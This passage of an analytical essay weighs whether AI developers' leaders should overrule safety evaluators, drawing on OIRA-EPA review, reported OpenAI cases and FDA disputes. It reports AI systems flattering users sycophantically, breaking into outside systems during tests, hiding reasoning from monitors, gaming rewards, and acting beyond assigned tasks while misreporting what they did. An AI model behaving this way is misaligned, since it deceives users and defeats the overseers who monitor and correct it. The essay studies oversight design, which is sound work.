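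OIRA was probably not the main source of political pressure on EPA's scientists. Of the 1,586 EPA employees who replied to a 2007 survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, nearly 100 described interference by OMB as a major hindrance to the agency's scientific integrity. *Respecting EPA* (Cannon 2011) reports, apparently from the same survey, that 889 scientists had experienced political pressure at least once in five years, and nearly 400 had seen EPA's policymakers misrepresent scientists' work. Wagner agrees that an agency's own political appointees may be a greater threat than OIRA. One appointee at the Interior Department bullied staff scientists and changed the scientific record on dozens of species and habitats that were candidates for protection.

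### Separating the evidence from the decision

Wagner wants political officials to argue openly with the experts instead of editing their work. Under her proposal, an agency's scientists would write their own reports, and anyone who suggested a change, including the agency's political appointees, would have to do so on the public record. The agency would record every change the White House requested at any stage, and the White House would explain the technical ones.

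In return for this protection, the scientists would have to submit their analysis to public comment and outside review. The agency would also have to consult political officials when it chose which questions to study, and again when it chose between policies.

Wagner concedes that critics largely discredited the National Research Council's division between assessing and managing risks as impractical. Scientists who estimate a risk have to make judgements about gaps in the data, and those judgements affect policy. She therefore proposes separating only particular tasks, such as collecting studies, judging their quality and setting out the assumptions behind competing models. The experts would summarise the evidence and the options, and the politicians would have to defend their choice against that summary.

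EPA already follows most of this procedure for its air pollution limits, which shows that it is workable. But Wagner found dozens of technical changes in those same rules. EPA had limited political influence while its scientists wrote their reports, but it had not consistently recorded what OIRA asked for afterwards. Protecting the experts' draft achieves little if someone can later change it without a record.

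### What EPA's leaders said

Bressman and Vandenbergh (2006) studied OIRA review from the agency's side in *Inside the Administrative State*. They interviewed 30 of the 34 living officials who had held EPA's top political posts under George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton, and asked them 107 questions. About 28 people answered most of the questions, and the answers differed little between the two administrations.

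Three-quarters of the officials said that OIRA often or always sought changes that made rules less protective of health and the environment, and 89% said that it rarely or never sought changes that made them more protective. They also thought OIRA gave more weight to short-term costs and benefits, which favours industry when companies pay now and the public benefits later.

Their answers on coordination were less one-sided. About two-thirds said OIRA at least sometimes helped coordinate EPA's rules with those of other agencies, but 71% said it rarely or never helped EPA avoid inconsistencies among its own rules.

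The same officials also saw some good in the review, which seems to have improved some of EPA's work. About 61% thought OIRA's staff usually knew enough to review EPA's rules meaningfully. One said that the threat of OIRA had strengthened EPA's economic analysis and later helped the agency in court. Another said that "you had to sharpen the arguments", both scientific and moral.

Katzen (2007) disputed the survey's conclusions in *A Reality Check on an Empirical Study*. She thought EPA was a poor choice for a study of agencies in general because it attracts people with unusual faith in regulation. She also pointed out that political appointees take part in only a fraction of the exchanges with OIRA and would naturally resent being told what to do by OIRA's civil servants. Both sides have a stake in the argument, since Katzen had run OIRA under Clinton and Vandenbergh had been chief of staff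 to EPA's administrator during the same administration.

They also disagreed about who was doing the overruling. About 71% of the officials said OIRA's career staff acted independently of their political superiors at least sometimes, and one Clinton appointee said OIRA took positions that were not the President's. Katzen replied that her staff had cleared everything important with her. The answer matters for Kagan's argument that presidential control makes government more accountable, because voters cannot hold a president responsible for a civil servant's personal view. A similar problem would arise if Ferrier's head of research told the evaluators to soften their report because "leadership wants it", without asking the chief executive.

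Lisa Heinzerling described the same confusion in *Inside EPA* (2014), her account of two years at the agency under Barack Obama. According to NYU Law, she was its associate administrator for policy. There was a written procedure for escalating disputes, but she could not recall hearing of the Vice President taking part in one. It was often hard to tell who was making the decision, and OIRA did not tell EPA which departments or people had raised the concerns it passed on. *Lisa Heinzerling Reflects on OIRA-EPA Relationship* (Freeman, 2013) quotes her calling the distribution of authority "ad hoc and chaotic". She also thought environmental rules fared especially badly, according to a summary in Administrative Law Matters' *Keeping a Close Eye on the Tsar*.

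Heinzerling's account is one official's recollection of one agency, and she had lost some of the arguments she describes. But it fits the survey, although the survey covered earlier presidents. Her account and Sunstein's can also both be true, since OIRA could have consulted other departments widely while telling EPA little about who had objected.

### Lobbying during the review

Review by a second office gives companies a second chance to change a rule. Wagner collects several counts of who uses that chance. In a 2003 study, Steven Croley found that 56% of OIRA's meetings with outsiders about rules were with industry alone and 10% were with public interest groups alone. Rena Steinzor and colleagues later found that 65% of attendees at such meetings represented industry, about five times the share who represented public interest groups.

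GAO's 2003 study comes closer to showing that companies influenced OIRA than meeting attendance does, because it compared what companies asked for with what OIRA did. Companies or their representatives had met with OIRA about 11 of the 25 rules that OIRA significantly affected. In 7 of those 11, OIRA took the companies' side, sometimes using identical words.

Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied a much larger sample, more than 1,500 rules that OMB had reviewed. They found that rules were more likely to change during review when interest groups lobbied. This was also true when only businesses lobbied, but they did not find the same when only public interest groups did. Companies may lobby hardest over rules that were likely to change anyway, which could explain some of the association. Even so, the association is hard to reconcile with the idea that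 OIRA mainly gathers neutral information.

Secrecy harms agency experts as much as the lobbying does. EPA logs its contacts with industry. William Reilly, who ran EPA under the first President Bush, found it "profoundly frustrating" to follow the logging rules and then see the same companies lobby White House officials off the record. Clinton's order later required OIRA to log its own meetings, but the requirement did not cover every White House office that takes part in a review.

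### How agencies avoid review

An agency may try to avoid OIRA review of a rule, which Jennifer Nou called "self-insulation" in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review* (2013). In her theory, an agency has more reason to do this when it expects the President to disagree, and what it does depends on its resources and on the likelihood of a reversal. It can also make a reversal harder by putting more research into the rule, because the White House then needs more expertise to challenge it.

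Suppose EPA values its river rule at 100 points and sees a 40% chance that OIRA will weaken it to a version worth 50. The rule is then worth 80 points on average. If EPA could instead publish informal guidance worth 85 points without review, it would do so, even though it would prefer the rule if OIRA did not exist.

*Responding to Agency Avoidance of OIRA* (Mendelson and Wiener, 2014) lists twelve ways agencies can avoid or weaken review. The table applies them to the invented river rule.

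| Tactic | How EPA might use it |
|---|---|
| Understating the impact or splitting the rule | Issue four rules costing $75 million each, because the fullest analysis starts at $100 million |
| Guidance documents | Publish advice that most factories will treat as binding |
| Other informal statements | Set out the policy in a letter or manual |
| Combining rules | Package the limit with rules that OIRA wants |
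| Obfuscation | Write a cost analysis that is hard to check |
| Private or international standards | Refer to a limit written by an engineering body |
| Leaving it to the states | Encourage states to set the limit |
| Settling lawsuits | Promise an environmental group, in a court settlement, to issue the limit |
| Enforcement lawsuits | Sue a factory and make the limit part of the outcome |
| Case-by-case decisions | Write the limit into individual permits |
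| Building coalitions | Win over other departments before OIRA objects |
| Being an independent agency | Not available to EPA, and much less useful to other agencies since Trump's 2025 order |

Mendelson and Wiener point out that agencies deal with OIRA repeatedly. If OIRA catches EPA using guidance to avoid review and is harder on it afterwards, the guidance might be worth only 60 points to EPA. EPA would then do better to submit the rule if the chance of getting caught was above 20%. They therefore expect agencies to rarely use tactics that OIRA can easily spot, such as splitting rules, and to rely more on lawsuits and settlements. In 1993, OIRA's head read in the *Washington Post* about new meat and poultry labels that the Agriculture Department had not sent for review, and made the department submit them.

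The evidence suggests that agencies avoid OIRA review less often than the theory might predict. Alex Acs and Charles Cameron studied 25 agencies from 1995 to 2010. Agencies that OIRA reviewed heavily did not propose fewer major rules and showed no sign of splitting them. They did produce more minor rules when OIRA reviewed a larger share of their work, which is consistent with some avoidance. Acs and Cameron called their measure coarse, and it could not show whether agencies hid the particular rules they expected to lose. Connor Raso found that concern about agencies' use of guidance was overstated, but that study examined avoidance of public comment, not OIRA review.

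A student note in the *Harvard Law Review* found that at three agencies, between 18% and 30% of the rules that OIRA eventually treated as economically significant had started with a lower label. But the note took the first label from a preliminary list of plans, so many of the lower labels may have been early guesses rather than attempts to escape review.

### Whether experts leave or stop learning

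None of these studies tracked whether scientists resigned or stopped keeping up with their field after OIRA changed their findings, so we can't use them to determine whether OIRA drives experts away. The incentive models behind the case for a veto predict that people investigate less when someone can overrule them, but the evidence from EPA is mixed.

According to Wagner, EPA's scientific procedures became more rigorous during three decades of OIRA review, and came to involve more outside scientists and more public comment. Michael Livermore has argued that OIRA's demand for cost-benefit analysis may even have strengthened EPA, because the agency's economists became good enough to influence the methods OIRA uses. If research protects a rule from reversal, as Nou suggests, the threat of reversal can give an agency a reason to do more research.

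It may not be the most useful kind of research, though. Wagner thinks agencies have learned to present policy choices as technical ones, because the White House can win a dispute about values more easily than one about a computer model. The National Academies repeatedly criticised EPA for burying the main assumptions in its reports. An AI evaluator who expects executives to argue with every judgement might similarly write 200 pages of test results and leave the recommendation vague.

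Leaders also need experts to carry out their own plans. Bednar (2025) surveyed federal executives who work on rules and argued that agencies often lack the staff and skill to put a president's policies into effect. That gives a president a self-interested reason to preserve expertise, although it does not show that OIRA review has reduced that expertise.

### Who profits from overruling

An OIRA official earns the same salary whether or not EPA agrees to weaken the river rule, but Ferrier's chief executive may own shares that rise in value if the model goes on sale in May. OIRA has biases too, since it works for a president who needs votes and it hears mostly from industry. But if EPA's former leaders are right, central review leaned towards industry even without a personal profit motive. Executives who do have one need more watching, which favours a veto.

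The profit motive also makes it harder to defend executives by pointing to OIRA's record. When OIRA recommended a cheaper design for the cooling-water rule, EPA could at least compare industry's savings with the lost benefits to wildlife, and OIRA kept none of the savings. When Ferrier's chief executive says that a delay is too expensive, the company is estimating a cost that it would have to pay itself.

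### What happens when nobody agrees

OIRA is a generalist office, but because its power is to block rules, it is more like a safety team with a veto than a chief executive who overrides such a team. When EPA and OIRA cannot agree, the rule usually isn't issued, whereas when Ferrier's evaluators and chief executive cannot agree, the model goes on sale.

Much of the criticism of OIRA therefore applies to a badly designed safety team veto. A safety team could hold a model for months without explanation and consider only the danger. Critics of unexplained delay at OIRA should also want safety teams to give reasons and meet a deadline.

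But OIRA can still clear the river rule next year, although people will have become ill in the meantime. Ferrier cannot undo some releases at all. An override is also quick. Ferrier's chief executive questioned the evaluators for an hour and kept the launch date, whereas OIRA's slow exchanges with EPA at least give both sides time to find a better rule. For releases that nobody can undo, this difference favours giving the reviewers a veto, provided they have to explain it.

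### Law, courts and the public record

Congress usually gives the power to issue a rule to the agency's Senate-confirmed head, who can refuse OIRA's suggestions. Companies can sue, and a court can strike down a rule that the agency has not explained, as one did with the ozone standard. No statute gives Ferrier's evaluators the power to decide anything themselves, and no court will review the chief executive's reasons for overruling them. The chief executive can also reassign them, which OIRA cannot do to EPA's scientists.

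This difference is a reason to set conditions on overrides. Written reasons, notice to the board and protection for objectors would supply some of what the law gives an agency. Without such conditions, executives would have more freedom than OIRA has ever had.

OIRA's history also shows how such conditions fail. Agencies and OIRA have followed the disclosure rules in Clinton's order unevenly, and no one can enforce them in court. In Bressman and Vandenbergh's survey, 97% of the officials said that White House involvement was invisible or only somewhat visible to the public. A developer could keep its promise to record overrides just as unevenly unless someone outside management, such as the board or a regulator, can demand the records.

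Even the courts' remedy is flawed. When a court finds that a rule lacks an explanation, it sends the rule back to the agency, which then has to invent reasons for a change the White House made. Wagner compares OIRA to a ghostwriter, who can take more risks because someone else's name is on the work. A developer could avoid this problem. At Ferrier, the evaluators should sign the report on the tests, the chief executive should sign the decision to go ahead, and neither should write the other's reasons.

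### What each side knows

OIRA has its own economists and can draw on what other departments know, much as Ferrier's chief executive can draw on the sales, finance and legal staff. Some AI executives also understand the technology far better than OIRA's two scientists could have understood all the research on air pollution. This comparison favours leadership, at least on questions the evaluators have not studied.

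By the time a rule reaches OIRA, EPA's administrator has weighed the science against costs, politics and the law. Ferrier's evaluators, by contrast, have looked only at the danger, so the chief executive may be the first person to consider the hospital group or the bank. If nobody could overrule the evaluators, nobody at Ferrier could decide by weighing the danger against other considerations, as EPA's administrator does before OIRA review. *Controlling Presidential Control*, by Watts, criticises the habit of treating presidential influence as bad and technocratic decisions as good, and a company's reviewers deserve no more automatic trust than an agency's.

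This argument doesn't extend to the test results. The rule that best fits OIRA's experience lets leaders add their own evidence but not edit the specialists' findings. Ferrier's chief executive could write that attackers will probably switch to a rival's model, and the board could judge that prediction separately. The report would still include the findings that the model broke into 29 practice networks and that attackers got past the filter 11 times.

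### Who would try to avoid review at a developer

At a developer, the product teams have a reason to avoid review because they want to release models. In their versions of the tactics Mendelson and Wiener list, a team could describe a new model as a minor update, release it in several small steps, call it a research preview or let a partner company launch it first. Microsoft's alleged test of GPT-4 in India would be an example of the last tactic if the account is accurate.

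Giving evaluators a veto would make these tactics more attractive. In the river rule example, submitting the rule was worth 80 points to EPA when OIRA had a 40% chance of weakening it. At 60%, submitting it would be worth only 70, and EPA would do better to publish guidance instead, even if OIRA caught the guidance half the time. Similarly, a product team has more reason to keep its model away from evaluators who can block the release than from evaluators it expects the chief executive to overrule. On this point, the comparison with OIRA supports letting leadership overrule evaluators under set conditions. A company that prefers a veto would need to define "release" broadly and let the evaluators, not the product team, decide whether a model needs review.

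## What happened when AI developers overruled or heeded their reviewers

The public usually learns of a disagreement between a developer's reviewers and its leaders when the company explains a failure or an employee talks to a journalist. OpenAI gave an unusually frank explanation in May 2025, after it released a model that some of its testers had doubts about, then withdrew it within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

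On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please people. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that such behaviour can raise safety concerns, including about users' mental health.

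Before each launch, experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the new version, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version "felt" slightly off. OpenAI staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but the testers did not explicitly name it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, however, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the launch process.

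OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a few people's impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company says only that "we" made the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it came from the chief executive or someone much more junior.

By Sunday, staff could see a problem with the model's behavior. They changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not estimate how many the update had harmed.

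This was at most a borderline override, because the testers were model designers, not safety reviewers, and they reported an uneasy feeling without recommending a delay. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and user trials over the vibe checks. That seems right, but the user trial had a more specific flaw.

OpenAI judges these trials partly by how often users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the April update had also added those clicks to the rewards used in training. The trial therefore partly measured how well the model had learned to win the approval that training rewarded, and a sycophantic model would do well in both training and the trial. OpenAI believes that the new reward and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The testers' impressions were vague but did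 not depend on the clicks.

Requiring the decision-maker to give written reasons might have helped here. If they had written "we are going ahead because users liked it", someone who knew how OpenAI had trained the model could have pointed out the overlap. A veto might have helped less, since a tester with a vague worry about tone would probably have hesitated to block a launch.

OpenAI responded by promising to treat deception, hallucination (making things up), reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. Until then, it had used its tests for deception and hallucination mostly to track progress and seldom to block a launch. It did not announce any change in who would decide whether to launch.

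### Astra and the training pause

In 2026 OpenAI prioritized safety work over its schedule several times. The dates below come from the company's announcements and from *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI models break into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
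| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it cannot rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model |
| 18 August | The largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts that run |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra has reached the Critical level |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| Late September | OpenAI announces another temporary halt, this time to training its top models on tasks that involve external tools |
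| 28 September | OpenAI confirms that it will not release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra |

OpenAI explained in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its concern about Astra came from several days of internal tests and from experts' assessments. It reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August and published it the next day. In its announcements that month, OpenAI did not say what the Safety Advisory Group recommended or mention any disagreement with leadership. Nobody is known to have objected to Astra as Ferrier's evaluators objected to a May release. The case therefore shows OpenAI acting on its evaluators' findings, but not how it handles reviewers who want to stop when executives want to continue.

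The evidence was much stronger by September. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In a separate expert-led assessment, it built an attack on a well-protected browser that let it run commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

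OpenAI went ahead with the release because it believed its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, either from people using Astra for attacks or from the model breaking into systems without anyone asking it to.

To address the first danger, OpenAI had trained Astra to refuse more firmly. The model turned down 91.5% of requests in a set designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Its 8.5% failure rate is not really comparable with the 5.5% that Ferrier's evaluators considered too high, because OpenAI's figure measures only the model's own refusals. Astra also had separate filters around it, and OpenAI at first limited access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

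To test for the second danger, OpenAI ran tests based on the Hugging Face break-in. It gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

OpenAI monitors the reasoning that the model writes down as it works, as a second layer of protection. But its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* disclosed that models of this class could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions. The company said it had mostly seen this after instructing the models to evade monitoring, and thought the problem might largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning. It also stressed that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety restrictions.

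This is reassuring about Astra's usual behaviour, but less so about the monitors. They are meant to catch a model whose training has failed, and such a model might also try to hide what it is doing. Someone at OpenAI decided that this remaining risk was acceptable, and if a reviewer disagreed, the public has not heard about it.

Before the release, Altman wrote that "no one fully understands the consequences" of such capable AI, according to TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'*. On launch day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called Astra a "generational leap" and told reporters that he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it might be Critical, which is about two weeks less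 than Ferrier's evaluators wanted for a new filter.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

The framework's guideline is to halt development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, but OpenAI's action was closer to slowing down than to halting.

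On 7 August OpenAI paused only the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security controls. By 18 August some training and testing was running again under those controls, but a significant amount remained paused. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment research to the more secure systems first. The two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI has not attributed it to the Critical threshold.

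Whether this met the guideline depends largely on what "specified" means. OpenAI published a list of security controls on the same day as its warning about Astra. If that list was enough, OpenAI met the guideline almost at once, and its later pauses were extra caution. If the guideline requires safeguards that already work, OpenAI should arguably have stopped all development of Astra until it had tested them. That reading fits the framework's separate rule that a Critical model needs adequate safeguards during development.

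It would also be a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that the guideline did not apply in August because it did not confirm the Critical level until 1 September. The company has said elsewhere that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule that out, and in August it applied its strictest security rules to Astra. The timing is still awkward, because OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it told the public that Astra was definitely Critical, and it announced both in the same document.

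The second halt, to training with external tools, came about four weeks after the restart, despite the stricter rules of August. OpenAI may have restarted too early, but the halt may also have had a different cause.

OpenAI said the slowdown caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said it might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. So the company's leaders do sometimes accept serious setbacks to research for safety, but they had unusually strong reasons that summer. Their models had just attacked another company, and a second attack during training would have been very hard to explain.

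They may also have been worried about losing staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without a pause. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had already left after less than a year. If Freedman is right, specialists have some power that no framework gives them, because a developer cannot easily replace people who understand its models. They can use that power only if they are willing to leave, and each resignation removes someone who might have objected next time.

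### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The company's researchers raised concerns while testing it, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), another summary of the Wall Street Journal's reporting. GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore a better example of leadership heeding its specialists than the original Astra, although the researchers' own words are not public.

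Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave two reasons for the cancellation. The model went beyond its assigned task by taking further actions without asking permission, including in other companies' software, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Jain told the Journal that the model had performed worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, though Kanchwala notes that the newspaper did not identify the evaluations.

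Each fault makes the other more serious. If an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) deletes the wrong files and admits it, the user can restore them. If it reports that everything went well, the user may not find out until they need the files.

Kanchwala and Gangwar attribute the decision to OpenAI without naming the person who made it. Jain's public explanation makes it likely that the safety staff agreed, but doesn't show whether they had to persuade anyone. The case would be strong evidence that advice works if Altman had wanted to launch and Jain had talked him out of it, but it would reveal little about what happens when they disagree if everyone had read the results and reached the same conclusion.

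The decision also fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update. In April 2025 OpenAI used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and 17 months later deception was one reason it stopped a launch. This objection was easier to act on because Jain had two evaluations where the new model did worse than the old one, while the GPT-4o testers had only their impressions. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would now cancel a release because of impressions alone.

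Cancelling GPT-6.1 also did OpenAI less harm than it might seem. The company had released GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, so customers already had a very capable model, and it published the system card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. Still, the announcement came the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where Gangwar thought the company might have unveiled GPT-6.1, and this timing suggests that executives did not care only about publicity.

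People outside OpenAI cannot check whether the model was too dangerous to release, because they don't know how far it dropped in the two evaluations or what result would have been good enough. Withholding the model also does not remove the danger inside the company, since a model that exceeds its instructions can do harm in a research lab too, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. According to Ray, Jain told reporters that OpenAI wanted development to be safe both within the company and in its products.

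### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Between the Hugging Face break-in and the first warning about Astra, OpenAI divided the work of its Preparedness team among existing teams. The Financial Times dated the change to the end of July and described it as disbanding the team. Constantin reported that OpenAI denies disbanding it.

No reviewer is known to have objected to the change, and nobody appears to have lost a job over it. The dispute matters because the change might affect later objections. Constantin's original article reported that the company called the change streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and argued that no single team could now see all the risks together. A reviewer responsible only for cyber risk, for example, may not notice that a model is slightly worse in three areas when no single decline would justify a delay.

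OpenAI replied that the leaders for each risk all report to Jain. This is a partial answer, because she can still compare their findings. But she also manages them, and if she disagrees with one of them, there may no longer be a separate assessment from the old team to support that leader's objection.

Constantin published the article without asking OpenAI for comment, and later wrote that this had been a mistake. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Both accounts could be accurate if the newspaper meant that a separate team no longer existed and OpenAI meant that people still did the same work.

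OpenAI's later actions make it less likely that it reorganised its reviewers to silence them. About a week after the reported change, evaluators found that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI published the finding within a day. In September it cancelled GPT-6.1. The change could still slowly weaken the reviewers, as new people join who have never worked in a separate team.

### What employees told Axios in November

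On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI thought the newest internal models were unsafe to release. The sources cited internal tests in which the models had become difficult, and perhaps impossible, to contain or control.

The sources gave two technical reasons. More capable models get better at cheating to earn rewards in reinforcement learning, including by getting around safeguards. The most advanced models had also begun to hide their reasoning from monitors or write a misleading "cover story". One researcher expected that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully", at which point many existing methods would stop working.

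The employees disagreed about what to do. Some thought that researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some suggested keeping the best models inside the companies and letting outsiders benefit from them through products for science, mathematics or business. A veto could not settle this disagreement by itself, because the specialists holding it would first have to agree whether to block the release or the training.

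The employees' fear that executives would choose profit over safety is harder to assess. Mills does not describe a release that executives approved against a written objection, and the models were still unreleased. The researchers may have good reason to worry, but their worry is not evidence that executives overruled them. People willing to talk to a journalist may also be more worried than their colleagues.

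OpenAI answered Mills by pointing to its new safety requirements. A few days earlier, it had published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes containing models during research, monitoring them when staff use them and protecting against misuse after release. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. Anthropic had delayed the first stage of a recent model's training so it could improve security.

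In its reply, Anthropic identifies a weakness in the proposal to keep models internal, which is that an unreleased model can also harm outsiders. Axios reported in August that Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to systems during testing that year, after someone accidentally gave them an internet connection. A safety team that could block only public releases would have no power over such tests.

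Executives have publicly acknowledged much of the danger their employees described. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on AI development, and Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. In September, Anthropic's leadership urged developers to slow down, and Altman supported the idea. The remaining disagreement may be more about whether one company should stop when others have not than about whether the models are dangerous, and executives who favour a general slowdown can still overrule a reviewer who asks their company to slow down alone.

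### Why the public cases are a poor sample

People tend to hear about an override when it goes badly. If Ferrier releases its model in May and nothing goes wrong, the evaluators have no reason to call a journalist and the company has no reason to mention their objection. Cases where leaders quietly defer to reviewers are just as hard to see. If the chief executive had agreed to wait until June, customers might have heard only that the model needed more work.

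Invented figures show how misleading this could be. Suppose reviewers across the industry object to 100 releases. Leaders heed 60 objections and overrule 40, and 4 of those 40 releases do serious harm. Journalists learn of 3 of the harmful overrides but only 1 of the 36 harmless ones, and companies announce 3 of the 60 cases in which they held back.

| | All cases | Cases the public knows about |
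|---|---|---|
| Objections | 100 | 7 |
| Share that leaders overruled | 40% | 57% |
| Share of overrides that did serious harm | 10% | 75% |

The public would conclude that leaders usually overrule their reviewers and usually regret it, and would be wrong on both counts. The public could also underestimate the harm from overrides, because victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used. If nobody traced any of the four harmful releases back to the developer, the only known override would be a harmless one, and overruling reviewers would look safe.

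Companies also choose which delays to announce. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed a model whose weights OpenAI intended to publish because the team needed more time to test for "high-risk areas". The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quotes Aidan Clark, who led the research, as saying that "this one can't be deprecated", meaning that OpenAI could not withdraw the model later. Neither man named anyone who had asked for the delay, so Altman may have followed a reviewer's advice or been more cautious than the reviewers.

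OpenAI also appears in these cases far more often than its competitors, which does not show that it has worse judgment. It published a detailed account of its mistake with GPT-4o and explained why it cancelled GPT-6.1. A developer that never discusses its testers' doubts would have a cleaner public record, even if it often overruled them. Punishing companies for admitting mistakes will therefore make future overrides harder to find.

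Even the GPT-4o case lacks the information needed to judge the decision fairly, which is how often the testers felt uneasy about good updates. OpenAI made five major updates to that model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. Suppose one of the five was bad and the testers felt uneasy about it. If they had also felt uneasy about two of the four good ones, only one in three of their warnings would have been right, and leadership would have had some reason to discount this one. If they had been happy with all four, a slight feeling that something was off should have been enough to delay the launch.

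## Were the overruling generalists right? Drug approval, spaceflight and banking

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a much fuller public record of internal disagreements than AI developers do. It publishes its outside advisers' votes, its staff's reviews of the drugs it approves and, in several famous cases, the reasons an official gave for overruling them. Later trials have tested some of those decisions, as accidents did in spaceflight and a financial crisis did in banking.

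### How often the FDA departs from advice

The FDA can ask a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug, but the vote doesn't bind it. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined 376 meetings with votes from 2008 to 2015. The agency departed from the advice in 83 cases (22%). Fierce Biotech's *FDA goes against AdComm votes 22% of the time, study finds* reports that the agency was stricter than its advisers in 62 of those cases, and that almost half of the 62 came in 2008 and 2009.

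A later study seems to contradict this. Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) found in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* that the FDA's actions matched 88% of votes from 2010 to 2021. When the FDA departed from a vote on a new drug, however, it was usually more lenient than the committee. There were 20 approvals after a vote against, while only 5 drugs never won approval after a vote in favour.

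Timing explains most of the difference. Daval and colleagues counted approvals up to November 2022, and drugs approved after a negative vote typically waited almost two years. By then the company often had new evidence. One year after the votes, the FDA had approved only 8 drugs against advice and had not yet approved 22 that its advisers supported. So while the evidence was fresh, the agency was usually more cautious than its advisers when they disagreed. FDA officials don't profit from a drug's launch, so their record is weak evidence of how executives at an AI developer would behave.

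The agency can also avoid a recorded disagreement by not asking an advisory committee for advice. It consulted a committee on 59% of the new drugs it approved in 2011 and 6% of those it approved in 2021, according to *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* (Craven, 2022).

Disputes inside the FDA are closer to Ferrier's. In *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration*, MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues (2020) read the files on 174 new drugs approved from 2011 to 2015 and found a recorded disagreement in 42. In 12 of these, the dispute was over whether to approve the drug. The FDA publishes such files only for drugs it approves, so we can't tell from them how often leaders rejected a drug that reviewers wanted to approve. The agency has since moved towards publishing one combined review per drug, and MacGregor and colleagues question whether dissent will still be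 visible.

### Eteplirsen

Boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy make almost no dystrophin, a protein that protects muscle cells, and most die before they are 40. Sarepta designed the drug eteplirsen to restore some dystrophin. Under accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease before anyone has proved that it helps patients. The drug must change a biological marker in a way that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the company must study the drug further.

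In the memo *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen* (Borio, 2016), the FDA's acting chief scientist described the dispute to the agency's head. In the best data, from 12 boys, dystrophin rose by 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level. The reviewers accepted that the rise was real but unanimously thought it too small to justify approval. The advisory committee voted 7 to 6 against accelerated approval. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, decided to approve eteplirsen anyway.

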